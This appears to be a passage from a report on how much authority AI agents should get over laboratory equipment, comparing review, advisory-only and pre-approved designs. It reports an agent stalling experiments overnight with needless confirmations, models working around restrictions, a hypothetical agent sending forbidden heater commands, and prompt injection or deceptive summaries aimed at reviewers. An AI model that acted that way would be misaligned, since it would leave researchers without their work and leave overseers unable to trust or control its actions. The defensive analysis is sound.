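The table applies only to this set-up. Replacing ethanol with water would change the temperature rows, and replacing it with diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C, would make the approved range dangerous. Similarly, the Boston College agent's motor steps were safe on one crystal but not on another. A laboratory should therefore repeat the sorting whenever the sample, solvent or equipment changes.

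### When a person's review is worth its cost

Where a mistake would only cost money, a short calculation can show whether to involve a person. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an agent gets a certain command harmfully wrong 0.5 percent of the time. A reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, and each review takes €3 of staff time. Reviews then prevent damage in 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.003 of cases, or three commands in every thousand. A review pays for itself when that fraction of the possible damage is worth more than the €3:

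possible damage > 3 / (0.005 × 0.6) = €1,000

The review costs €3 and saves an average of only 6 cents if the command puts a €20 sample at risk. It saves an average of €120 if the command could destroy a €40,000 detector. On these figures, a person should check the detector command, and the agent should run the sample command without review.

Review may still be the wrong way to protect the detector. The reviewer misses 40 percent of the errors, which leaves an average loss of 0.005 × 0.4 × 40,000 = €80 every time the agent sends the command. A voltage limiter might cost a few hundred euros and prevent nearly all of that loss. The calculation compares review only with no protection, so a laboratory should look for better protection before it accepts the result.

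Waiting can cost far more than the reviewer's time. If a request at two in the morning leaves the instrument idle until nine, and those hours are worth €200, the review costs €203 and is worthwhile only when the possible damage exceeds about €67,700. Even damage to the detector would fall below that threshold. QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, had this problem when it let Claude work on a laser system. elmerdata.ai reports that Claude often stopped for confirmation before steps it considered slightly risky, and experiments sometimes waited all night. QuEra still preferred an agent that was too cautious to one that was not cautious enough. A laboratory can avoid some of these delays by having someone approve the risky steps before going home.

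The error rate is often unknown, but the same formula gives the rate at which review breaks even, which is 3 / (0.6 × possible damage). For the €20 sample this is 25 percent, so the laboratory can skip review unless the agent is wrong more than a quarter of the time. For the detector it is one error in 8,000 commands. Even 200 faultless commands are far too few to show that an agent is that reliable. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 24,000 in a row, assuming errors are independent. In practice one misjudgment can lead to a whole series of wrong commands, as when Claude kept stirring the foam at Genentech. When the rate is unknown, it is sensible to assume it is high and keep the review until evidence shows otherwise.

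The reviewer's catch rate is just as uncertain, especially when requests are frequent. If it drops from 60 to 30 percent, the break-even damage doubles to €2,000.

Injury does not belong in this calculation. Including it would mean putting a price on someone's eye, and enough saved reviews could then appear to justify losing it. The laboratory would also keep the savings while a technician bore the harm. With these figures, one command in 500 is harmful and gets past the reviewer. At 50 commands a day, that happens every ten days on average, which would be unacceptable if each such command could injure a person.

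### How a trapped-ion laboratory divided its equipment

Wang and colleagues' experiment at Duke University holds a calcium ion and a molecule that contains calcium in a vacuum chamber. Electric fields keep them in place, and lasers cool and measure them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs that control the lasers and electronics, and what it may do depends on the equipment.

| Equipment or action | What the agent may do | Why |
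|---|---|---|
| Signals that set laser frequency and power, output voltages, digital switches | Run them without asking, if a simulation shows every operation within the device's limits | Numbers describe the hardware danger well |
| External waveform generator, which drives a magnetic coil | Use it only with a person's authorisation | The simulation does not cover it |
| Switching off the field that holds the ions | Do it only with a person's authorisation | All the ions escape |
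| Oxygen doser, which lets gas into the vacuum | Nothing, because the software refuses any script that operates it | Especially hazardous hardware |
| Oven that supplies atoms to the trap | Nothing, because the agent has no interface to it | Especially hazardous hardware |

The waveform generator needs human authorisation because the automatic check can't predict its output, though it is not obviously more dangerous than the lasers. A better simulator might therefore move it to a less restricted class, even if the agent stayed the same. One authorisation can cover a set number of uses, so a person doesn't have to approve each one.

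The laboratory keeps the doser and the oven from the agent in different ways. The checking software blocks access to the doser's gas valve and high-voltage line because the operators marked them as denied, so this protection depends on the configuration being correct. The oven runs from a separate power supply over its own serial link, so a configuration error would not connect the agent to it. For this reason, equipment the agent never needs is best left unconnected.

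Withholding the oven from the agent also makes some other mistakes more serious. If the agent loses the ions, a person has to reload them, so the agent cannot undo switching off the trap. Before a laboratory withholds a command, it should check whether the agent needs it to recover from the effects of another.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how their software treats unlisted equipment. In describing the checks, they write that it blocks a script that uses an unlisted device and refers it to a person, but in summarising the system's limits, they write that an unlisted channel passes. Anyone copying the design should first test it with a harmless unlisted device.

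The agent could still do plenty of useful work under these restrictions. It built a calibration routine in five stages and needed the operator's advice in only one. With more guidance, it used the waveform generator to cancel magnetic noise from the power line, and the ion kept its quantum state nearly ten times longer. However, the limits protect only the hardware. A script can satisfy all of them and still run an experiment that makes no sense, and the laboratory relies mainly on the agent's later measurements to catch such mistakes.

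### Authority only to stop

Some laboratories may want an agent to watch an experiment and stop it, but do nothing else. At the University of Washington, doctoral student Zihao Song used MHS to let an agent supervise quantitative PCR, which copies a stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling and tracks the amount by fluorescence. Too few cycles leave too little DNA, and too many can distort the mixture, so someone has to watch the fluorescence curve. Anthropic describes the agent as halting the procedure at the right moment. In elmerdata.ai's more cautious version, the agent recognises the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, it halts the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C.

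Anthropic describes an agent that can stop the reaction itself, while elmerdata.ai describes one that needs a person to approve each stop. Both arrangements spare the researcher the tedious part. Asking first works if the researcher is awake and an extra cycle or two does little harm. If nobody will answer before morning, the agent is more useful when it can stop the reaction on its own, because the researcher can't undo extra cycles but can usually run more after an early stop.

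A mistaken stop often does little harm, so permission to stop a run is a good one to grant first. But frequent checks produce frequent false alarms. If an agent checks a run once a minute for ten hours and wrongly decides to stop at 0.5 percent of those 600 checks, the laboratory should expect about three false stops. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 95 percent. Requiring two or three bad readings in a row would reduce false stops, if the danger allows a few minutes' delay.

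In some experiments, stopping the equipment is itself dangerous. Turning off the holding field in the trapped-ion experiment loses the ions, even though it might look like a safe shutdown. The consequences can be worse in chemistry. If a reaction gives off heat, stopping the stirrer can create hot spots, and stopping the coolant can let the temperature rise uncontrollably. An agent that cut all power to the reactor to prevent an accident could therefore cause one. The stirrer in the reactor example has a minimum speed for this reason.

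The list should therefore split "stop" into several commands. The agent might be free to turn off the reactor's heater but unable to turn off its stirrer or coolant. The laboratory also has to define the state each device should end in, such as the 4 °C hold in Washington or a microscope tip withdrawn from the surface. Restarting belongs in a stricter class than stopping, because the fault may still be there.

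### Safe settings, dangerous products

Sorting commands protects people and equipment from an agent's mistakes, but it does much less to control what the laboratory makes. The same reactor can produce a dye or a poison at 60 °C, and every command may be within its limits in both cases.

AutoDNA, whose developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, has made this problem more concrete. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and agents search the literature, choose reagents, write the code and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the laboratory used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back accurately, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). In an earlier run, which Wu and colleagues describe in their 2025 preprint, the laboratory wrote a quotation from Stephen Hawking into 78 DNA strands,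 each eight letters long, and people only had to replenish the reagents.

Most of the individual operations are harmless. AutoDNA gives its agents two commands for the thermal cycler, one to set a temperature and one to start the reaction. To detect a particular DNA sequence, an agent set the cycler to 39 °C for five minutes at a time. Under the six tests, that command would rightly be free or within limits. But the temperature does not show what is in the tube. The laboratory builds DNA by adding one letter at a time in repeated cycles. The order of the letters determines what the DNA can do, but changing the order need not change the settings much.

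Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports several objections to AutoDNA. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubts that it has enough human oversight, because a user can set up an experiment and then lose track of it. James Zou, who wrote a commentary to accompany the AutoDNA paper, argues that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity", or protection against the misuse of biology. AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it, which Turner notes can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in place. However, a correctly written program for making something harmful would pass the same test.

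Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, accepts much of this. Chen says the laboratory would need a biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

The evidence so far does not show that AutoDNA lets novices do dangerous work. Turner points out that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and that experts built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and helped when some equipment failed. The developers also did not measure how much the system would help an untrained person. Opening it to more people would also have benefits. Its diagnostic test identified the same positive samples as a test done by hand, and its method for building DNA reached yields comparable to those of human experts. However, Wu and colleagues want to offer it to more non-experts, which would make the laboratory's staff less likely to know what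 each user is trying to make.

Having a person review every command would not solve this. At €3 a review, 11,382 operations would cost about €34,000, and the reviewer would mostly see temperatures, volumes and movements. A person can make a much better judgement by reviewing the experiment once, before it starts, when they can see the sequence, the materials, the purpose and the user's name. Zou also wants laboratories to screen experiments before they run, and Turner adds access controls and records of who authorised the work.

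A laboratory that can make biological or chemical products therefore needs a list of experiments as well as a list of commands. The agent might run routine tests with stock reagents freely, while a new DNA sequence would have to pass screening, and anything the screening flagged would go to a biosafety specialist. The laboratory would bar everyone from running some experiments, and it can also decline to stock certain materials. AutoDNA already rejects procedures when it lacks the reagents, although the check Wu and colleagues describe concerns supplies, not danger.

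If a laboratory screens each request separately, a user could split a prohibited experiment into parts that each look harmless. The laboratory therefore needs records that link requests from the same user and track where the products go. Turner argues that tests of such safeguards should give people access to the complete system, with agents that can act as well as answer questions. For AutoDNA, testers would submit requests the laboratory should refuse, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials, and count how many requests reach the instruments.

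## Building a system that can only advise

A laboratory can make an agent advisory-only by withholding every command that changes anything, instead of deciding command by command what the agent may do. This design can guarantee that the agent never operates the equipment itself only if the wiring and network, rather than the prompt, enforce the restriction.

### Separating the agent from the controls

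The heated reactor's temperature controller shares a control network with the stirrer, the pressure gauge and the chemist's computer. The agent needs readings from these devices but does not need to be connected to them.

The laboratory therefore starts by copying the data out. A small program called the collector runs inside the control network. It reads each device every ten seconds, for example, and sends a copy of the readings to a second computer outside. The agent sees only the copy. The safest link between the two computers is a data diode, which has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. A firewall that lets only the collector open a connection is cheaper, but an open connection usually carries traffic both ways, so a flaw in the collector's software could give something outside a way into the control network. With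 a diode, the collector gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so it should number its records to make any gap obvious.

Next, the laboratory withholds any passwords or keys that would let the agent write to a device. This is not enough, because many laboratory devices don't require one. Modbus, the protocol the temperature controller uses, has no log-in in its basic form, so any computer that can reach the controller over the network can usually change its setpoint. The agent's computer should therefore have no path to the controller. Some paths are easy to overlook. For example, some instruments run any file that appears in a certain shared folder, so an agent that can save files there effectively has write access. A remote-desktop session left open can give the agent the same access.

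The agent's analysis code also has to run outside the control network. Agents do much of their work by writing and running scripts, which is how the agent in Mandal and colleagues' study moved an atomic force microscope. On the chemist's computer, a script meant only to plot a temperature curve could load the driver and change the temperature, but it can't do that on the outside computer, where it runs in an environment with no network access. Running scripts there also prevents one stuck in a loop from freezing the computer running the reaction.

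Each recommendation should then list its sources and their times. A useful note might read: "Raise reactor 1 to 80 °C. Based on 60.1 °C at 14:32, the yield measured at 14:10 and version 3 of the procedure. Solvent not recorded. Disregard after 15:00." The chemist can see at once that the agent has no record of the ethanol. The times also reveal when a data feed has frozen, which could otherwise be mistaken for a stable reactor.

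Finally, the laboratory records both what the agent advised and what people did. The collector can automatically record what people did, because its copied readings show when the setpoint changed and to what value. The chemist only has to add a reason for rejecting or altering the advice. The agent should not be able to edit this log. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends preserving times, identities, calibration states and the origin of data as the work happens, because people cannot reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

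Before relying on the design, the laboratory should have someone try to switch on the lamp above the vessel from the agent's computer. The attempt should fail because the computer cannot reach the lamp. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever the network changes.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing connection

Suppose the agent can control the heater, but its prompt forbids using it. The agent checks the reactor once a minute, and in one of every 100,000 checks (an invented rate) it sends the heater a command anyway. Over a year it makes 525,600 checks, so the laboratory should expect about five forbidden commands. If the agent has no connection to the heater, the expected number of commands that reach the heater is zero, even with a worse model that tries to send one every day.

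Models sometimes work around obstacles in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions during testing or internal use.

A software permission is stronger than a prompt. If the agent's account is read-only, the control software rejects any write command it sends, whatever the model's reasoning. But, like the block on the gas doser at Duke, the permission works only while it is configured correctly, and an administrator's mistake or an update can undo it. Permissions are still much cheaper than separate networks, and may be good enough where the worst outcome is a spoiled sample, provided the laboratory tests them regularly.

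### Queries that make an instrument act

An agent that may only ask questions can still change an instrument if it sends the questions to the instrument directly. Many bench instruments accept SCPI, a standard set of text commands in which a question mark indicates a query. Allowing every command ending in a question mark and blocking the rest doesn't prevent such changes, as the table shows, although the details vary between instruments.

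| Query | What the instrument returns | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| `*TST?` | The result of a self-test | The instrument runs the test, which may interrupt its work or switch internal relays |
| `*CAL?` | Whether calibration succeeded | The instrument recalibrates itself, if it supports the command |
| `MEAS:RES?` | A resistance | The meter resets its measurement settings and sends a current through the sample |
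| `*ESR?` | A record of recent events, such as errors | The instrument clears the record |
| `SYST:ERR?` | The oldest error message | The instrument deletes the message from its list |
| `FETC?` | The latest stored measurement | Nothing new starts |

The resistance query can be destructive. A typical multimeter on its lower ranges sends about a milliampere through whatever it measures, which is harmless to a heating element but can burn out a nanoscale device. Reading the event record clears it, so if the agent reads an error first, the chemist's own monitoring program may check a second later and find nothing wrong.

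Some measurements damage the sample, however the query is worded. X-rays gradually destroy the order in a protein crystal, and electron beams break down biological material, so microscopists limit the exposure. An agent that asked for another image every time it was unsure could use up the allowed exposure without sending a "write" command.

Copying the data out largely solves this problem, because only the collector communicates with the instruments. It sends a fixed list of queries on a fixed schedule, and somebody has checked the list against the manual. But the agent can no longer follow up on anything suspicious in the data by itself. The Boston College agents, for example, depended on new scans of the surface. An agent that sees only copied data has to ask a person for the extra scan, and that person may reasonably wonder why the agent can't take it.

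### A proposed assistant for a detector at CERN

ALICE, one of the four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, studies the extremely hot matter that forms when heavy nuclei collide. Its Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detects collisions and provides the main signal for recording them. Without a working FIT, ALICE can't take physics data. Operators turn FIT on first and off last, according to *Coaching station for FIT on-call shifters* (2025). Data-taking runs around the clock for most of the year, so ALICE needs a large pool of trained experts on call.

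When some channels of the FIT detector start giving poor data, the person on shift has to find out quickly whether the cause is a brief communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware. The evidence is scattered across several programs, logbooks and manuals. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that would gather this evidence and suggest what to do. The paper reports no results, so it offers no evidence yet of how often the advice would be right.

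The assistant would search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give them to the model before it answers. The collection would contain only documents from ALICE's official tools, such as approved procedures and selected logbook entries. FIT experts would label each document with its type, the equipment it covers and the period for which it is valid. When a new procedure replaced an old one, they would remove the old one or mark it obsolete. Operators would see the document's identifier, version and date beside every answer. Labelling and updating the documents would be tedious for experts who are already short of time, but an assistant that presented an outdated reset procedure as current could be worse than no assistant.

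Separate software would detect faults by comparing readings with their recent medians and with known alarm patterns. A classifier trained on past incidents would label each fault informational, warning or critical. The language model would use this label when wording its advice but would not change the label. A misleading logbook entry might therefore distort the explanation of a critical fault, but the fault would still be labelled critical.

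During the pilot, the assistant could read measurements, alarm histories and documents, but could not take any control action. It would run on an isolated network without internet access, so CERN would have to host and maintain the language model itself. Laboratory tests would come before any use with the real detector.

Mermer and colleagues place the assistant inside the detector's control network. It would exchange data in both directions with the operators' control software and connect to FRED, the service that passes read and write commands towards the electronics. This is useful because the operator on shift would see the advice on the same screens as the alarms. But the plan appears to rely on permissions to keep the assistant read-only, and if somebody configured them wrongly, the assistant might be able to reach the electronics. Giving the assistant a copy of the data outside the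 network and showing its advice on a second screen in the control room would be less convenient but would provide a stronger guarantee.

The placement also prepares for a later stage, when the assistant would offer "Quick Commands", buttons for procedures that experts had approved and bounded in advance, such as resetting certain circuit boards under known safe conditions. The assistant would explain why it recommended the procedure and show the low-level operations involved. An operator with the right role would have to confirm, and other software would block the command if, say, the state of the beam made it unsafe. These precautions are sensible, but the assistant would stop being advisory-only with the first Quick Command. The laboratory would then rely on its checks to work, whereas an advisory-only assistant is supposed to give it no commands to check.

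To evaluate the assistant, Mermer and colleagues plan to have operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The software would record how long diagnosis takes with and without the assistant, how often operators intervene by hand, and how quickly answers arrive, with a target of a few seconds for 95 percent of them. The team would also use questionnaires to assess workload and trust.

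Some of these measures could improve while the advice got worse. A shifter who doesn't know the cause of a fault may mark a plausible wrong answer as correct, so experts should grade the answers again once the cause is known. A quick misdiagnosis would shorten the average time to diagnosis. The plan also counts fewer manual interventions as a success, but the number would also fall if the assistant persuaded operators to skip necessary ones.

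### Instructions to a person at the bench

People do much laboratory work by hand, so there is no controller for an agent to reach. LabOS, developed at Stanford and Princeton, gives advice through smart glasses. A camera in the frame films the researcher's hands, and a server compares the video with the written protocol in clips of five to ten seconds. The glasses then display the next step or a warning, for example that the researcher has broken sterile technique.

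*LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether general models could do this, using more than 200 videos of real laboratory work in which experts had labelled the steps and mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of four models at describing the procedure, scored 2.86 out of 5, and leading models scored only about 2 out of 5 at finding errors. The researchers then trained their own model on laboratory videos. Its largest version detected errors with more than 90 percent accuracy on videos not used in training, and it beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on every measure they tried.

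The general models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do much better. The 90 percent figure comes from recorded videos, and a working laboratory needs a very low rate of false alarms. An hour at the bench produces 360 to 720 clips. If the model misjudged just 2 percent of them, the researcher would get 7 to 14 wrong verdicts an hour and might soon stop reading the display.

Timing is another difficulty. A central question in *From Seeing to Acting* is whether help arrives before an error spreads. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a warning that appears as the wearer reaches for the wrong tube. With clips of five seconds or more, the warning may come after the liquid is already in the wrong tube. The system seems better suited to slow mistakes, such as leaving cells in a reagent for too long.

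Scientific American also reports that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training matched experts in a procedure to raise the amount of a protein in cells. Le Cong, one of the project's leaders, could not tell the two groups' results apart. That is encouraging, but the article gives no figures and no comparison with novices taught for a week by a good human teacher.

*Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* describes a second system. An expert films a procedure while explaining it, and the agent writes the protocol from the video. This reduces the risk of invented steps, which the system's developers had seen when models wrote protocols from general knowledge. People rated protocols for ten procedures at 4.1 out of 5 on average. The agent can also watch somebody else follow the protocol and point out any steps they miss.

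With glasses alone, the agent can act only through a person. But LabOS also uses a robotic arm for chores such as mixing, and in December 2025 Cong and colleagues revised their summary to list robots as well as glasses. A laboratory that adopts the glasses for safety should check whether the system also includes the arm.

### A file that somebody reviews before the robot runs it

AutoLabs, built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, writes instructions for a robot called Big Kahuna, which mixes, heats and stirs chemicals in rows of vials. Setting up an experiment can take weeks of discussion between a scientist and an engineer who knows the robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

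*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shortens this process. The user describes the experiment in ordinary language. A supervising agent delegates to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, plan the vial layout, specify heating and stirring, and write out the steps. The model then checks the steps for common errors. Ordinary code converts them into the robot's file format, and a person verifies the procedure before the robot runs it.

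The preprint *AutoLabs* (2025) reports tests of 20 versions of the system on five experiments, with ten runs of each. The researchers compared the results with correct procedures they had written by hand. On difficult syntheses, AutoLabs reached 0.89 out of 1 on a score that combines the share of its steps that were right with the share of the necessary steps it included. In the most accurate version, the typical error in the amount of a chemical was 3 percent of the range of correct amounts.

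These results came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have long since replaced. o3-mini, which reasons step by step, made far smaller errors than GPT-4o. When an instruction said to add an ingredient as a 1 percent solution, GPT-4o tended to treat the solution as the pure ingredient. A vial prepared that way could contain about a hundredth of the intended amount, and nothing in the file would look odd.

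Human input did not always improve the procedures. A systems engineer who knew the robot well reviewed them and improved most, but overlooked missing stirring commands and settings assigned to the wrong plate. Three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry experiments answered AutoLabs' questions but were told not to correct its mistakes, so their results don't show how well non-experts would review procedures. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their answers led to less accurate procedures than an automatic reply telling the system to use its best judgement, which suggests that a vague answer can be worse than none.

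There is less evidence from physical experiments. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the robot fully carried out two of the five experiments. It loaded the files for the first four without failure and had occasional trouble with the fifth. PNNL's announcement that AutoLabs succeeded "in every instance" therefore overstates the result, especially since a file can load perfectly and still describe the wrong experiment.

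A great advantage of a file over spoken advice is that other software can check all of it before anything moves. A short program could confirm that every heated plate has a stirring speed, and would have caught some of the errors the engineer missed. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that giving AutoLabs the robot's constraints in its prompt does not guarantee that it will follow them. They recommend that experts oversee the design while automatic checks handle the details, which seems right.

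*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, distinguishes "compiled" automation, where somebody translates the protocol into a formal language beforehand, from "interpreted" automation, where a model works more flexibly and may take unexpected actions. Compiled systems are more reliable, but the translation often takes more effort than the automation saves. AutoLabs does much of that translation, so it could make compiled automation worth the effort. It remains an adviser only while a person has to load the file it produces. If it could save files to a folder where the robot runs them automatically, it would be operating the robot.

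### The dangers that remain

An agent that can only advise cannot send a mistaken command, repeat a harmful one or do something nobody asked for. An outsider who takes over the agent also cannot use it to operate the equipment directly. But the agent can still affect the experiment through the people who read its advice.

Those people may follow bad advice, such as the Boston College agent's recommendation to replace a good microscope tip. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, makes such errors more likely, and results on LabSafety Bench suggest that some recommendations will be unsafe. The agent can help by stating an assumption that the reader can check. For example, a chemist who reads "safe only if the solvent boils above 90 °C" instead of "80 °C is optimal" knows to check the boiling point on the bottle.

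Text in the data the agent reads can also lead it to give bad advice. Language models cannot reliably separate information from instructions, so text in a logbook, a sample name or a supplier's manual may influence the model as if the user had written it. In a prompt injection, somebody plants such text deliberately. Mermer and colleagues recognise that searching documents increases this risk, and plan to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

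A note written in good faith can do the same harm. "Ignore the pressure alarm, the gauge is faulty" may have been good advice until somebody replaced the gauge. Filters that look for attacks would probably miss this, but an expiry date like those planned for FIT's documents would catch it. A laboratory should also keep the agent's old recommendations separate from its evidence. Otherwise the agent may write a guess in the logbook and later cite it as a fact.

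People can also give the agent write access without meaning to. Suppose the agent suggests a script to repair a gap in the temperature log, and the chemist pastes it into the control computer without reading it. The script runs with all the chemist's permissions. If one line resets the controller, the heater may return to an old setpoint. Here the advisory-only design gives less protection than pre-approved limits would, because no software checks the command against a range. The agent should therefore recommend a value, such as 70 °C, for the chemist to type in by hand. If a script is necessary, a second person should read it and test it away from the equipment first.

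The last problem is speed. Suppose the ethanol in the reactor is at 70 °C and a fault is warming it by 2 °C a minute. It will boil in about four minutes. The agent may notice within 30 seconds and send a correct message, but a chemist who needs five minutes to see the message and reach the heater will arrive too late. A faster model would save only a few seconds. The reactor needs a cut-out that turns off the heater automatically.

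## Having a person approve each command

With per-command approval, the chemist doesn't have to copy the agent's advice into the controller by hand. This saves time and avoids typing errors, and software can check each command before it runs. But the agent is now connected to the heater, and a bad command will run if the chemist approves it. If nothing else would stop that command, safety depends entirely on how well the chemist checks it.

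### Approving scripts at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, keeps electrons circling in a ring, where they give off X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations called beamlines. Losing the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour, and sometimes several hours. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, an agent that runs experiments on the ring itself.

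The assistant must write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan lists the steps and what each one needs from the others, so an operator can inspect or change it first. By default, the assistant's code can only read and analyse data. Code that changes a machine setting runs in a separate mode, and ALS requires an operator to approve all such write access. The operator can read the code before it runs, and the software keeps the scripts, logs and results.

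In Hellert and colleagues' experiment, a user asked the agent to test the ring's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets above and below the electron beam. The gap between the rows affects both the X-rays and the beam. The agent had to look up the widest and narrowest gaps of the past three days, then move each device from one to the other and back in 30 steps while measuring the beam's vertical size. The aim was to find out whether the size at a given gap depended on whether the gap was widening or narrowing, and the measurements showed no significant difference.

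The agent did this with three scripts. The first found the range of gaps, the second moved the magnets and the third drew the graphs. Only the second needed write access. It changed each device's gap about 60 times, with a five-second wait and a second of measurement each time, so each device took at least six minutes. One approval could start an hour's run covering up to ten devices and 600 movements.

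One approval for the whole script makes sense here, because nobody could usefully judge 600 requests to move a magnet slightly. But the operator then has to find any mistake by reading the script, and a wrong channel name is easy to miss. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, and the agent uses a search tool to match phrases such as "beam size" to channel names. If the match is wrong, an otherwise correct script could move the wrong device.

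Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparation time fell a hundredfold, from the several hours typically needed to write and debug the scripts by hand to a few minutes. The estimate is based on one task. The measurements still took about an hour, so cutting preparation from five hours to three minutes would make the whole job nearly six times faster. Hellert and colleagues do not report how long operators spent reviewing scripts or how many mistakes the operators caught.

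### Choosing from a fixed set of operations

*Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (Chan, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly restricted agent at the same facility. The agent builds a plan from predefined operations, such as scanning a motor between two positions in a set number of steps, and can't send its own commands to the hardware. The user sees the plan with all its values and can approve, change or reject it. The beamline's existing queue software then checks the approved plan against the equipment's limits and runs it. The motor controllers also have their own limits and hard stops.

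One test involved X-ray scans of five metals. Each metal starts to absorb X-rays strongly at a particular energy, its absorption edge, and the scan has to cover that energy. The agent looked up these energies in a reference database instead of generating them with the model. If a user asks for a manganese scan at 25,000 electronvolts, the agent detects the error and proposes a range around 6,539, which the user still has to confirm.

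A beamline scientist can check a plan like this against a textbook, which is much easier than checking a script. This agent is less flexible, since somebody would have to write new operations before it could attempt anything like the magnet-gap test. It also saved less time. An experienced user needed about four minutes to prepare the five scans by hand, and the agent needed about one.

Approval is a setting in both systems. The Accelerator Assistant's software can also be set to request approval only for sensitive operations, and Chan and colleagues write that execution "can require" the user's approval. A laboratory that copies either design should find out who can turn approval off.

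### When the reviewer can't read the code

*Agents and Lab Automation*, a blog post by Briefly Bio, which sells software for laboratory robots, argues that showing scientists the code is pointless because most of them don't program. The robot makers' own interfaces are little better, since many take days of training. Reviewers would also need to know the machine's layout and quirks, which in effect means being automation engineers. The company wants to show scientists the robot's actions in familiar terms and have ordinary validation and simulation software find errors that would stop or crash the robot.

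Briefly Bio has a commercial interest in that answer, but the objection is sound. Even the systems engineer who reviewed AutoLabs' procedures overlooked missing stirring commands. However, a scientist who approves a plain view of the actions is approving something that may not match the code the robot runs. Ordinary software should therefore produce the view from the exact commands that will run. A summary written by the agent could leave out an important step, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to deceive reviewers.

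Programmers face a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, finds that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, a chemist who sees only "run calibration.py" can't tell what the script will do.

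### How carefully people check agents' requests

Software developers have far more experience than scientists of approving what agents do. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do refuse when they have something substantial to judge. (Some of those rejections are presumably matters of taste.)

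Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one of the commands they were asked to approve with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that used a model to screen each command blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands.

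The testers were not risking their own projects, so scientists protecting an expensive detector would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that asks people less often. Even so, the drop over a session is worrying for anyone who plans to have a reviewer click through requests all day. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

The same figures show that a second check can add little. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands.

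People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, and the group blocked 59.6 percent of these. They refused about 6 percent of the actions that the task required. The conditions were favourable, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Even so, 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested but helpful-looking call to the airport.

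In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The cause may be approval fatigue, in which people stop scrutinising requests because there are so many. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, similarly suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

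### Following a confident mistake

Automation bias is a problem as well as fatigue, and it can affect a fresh reviewer on the first request of the day. Medical researchers have measured this bias by planting wrong advice in cases where they know the right answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

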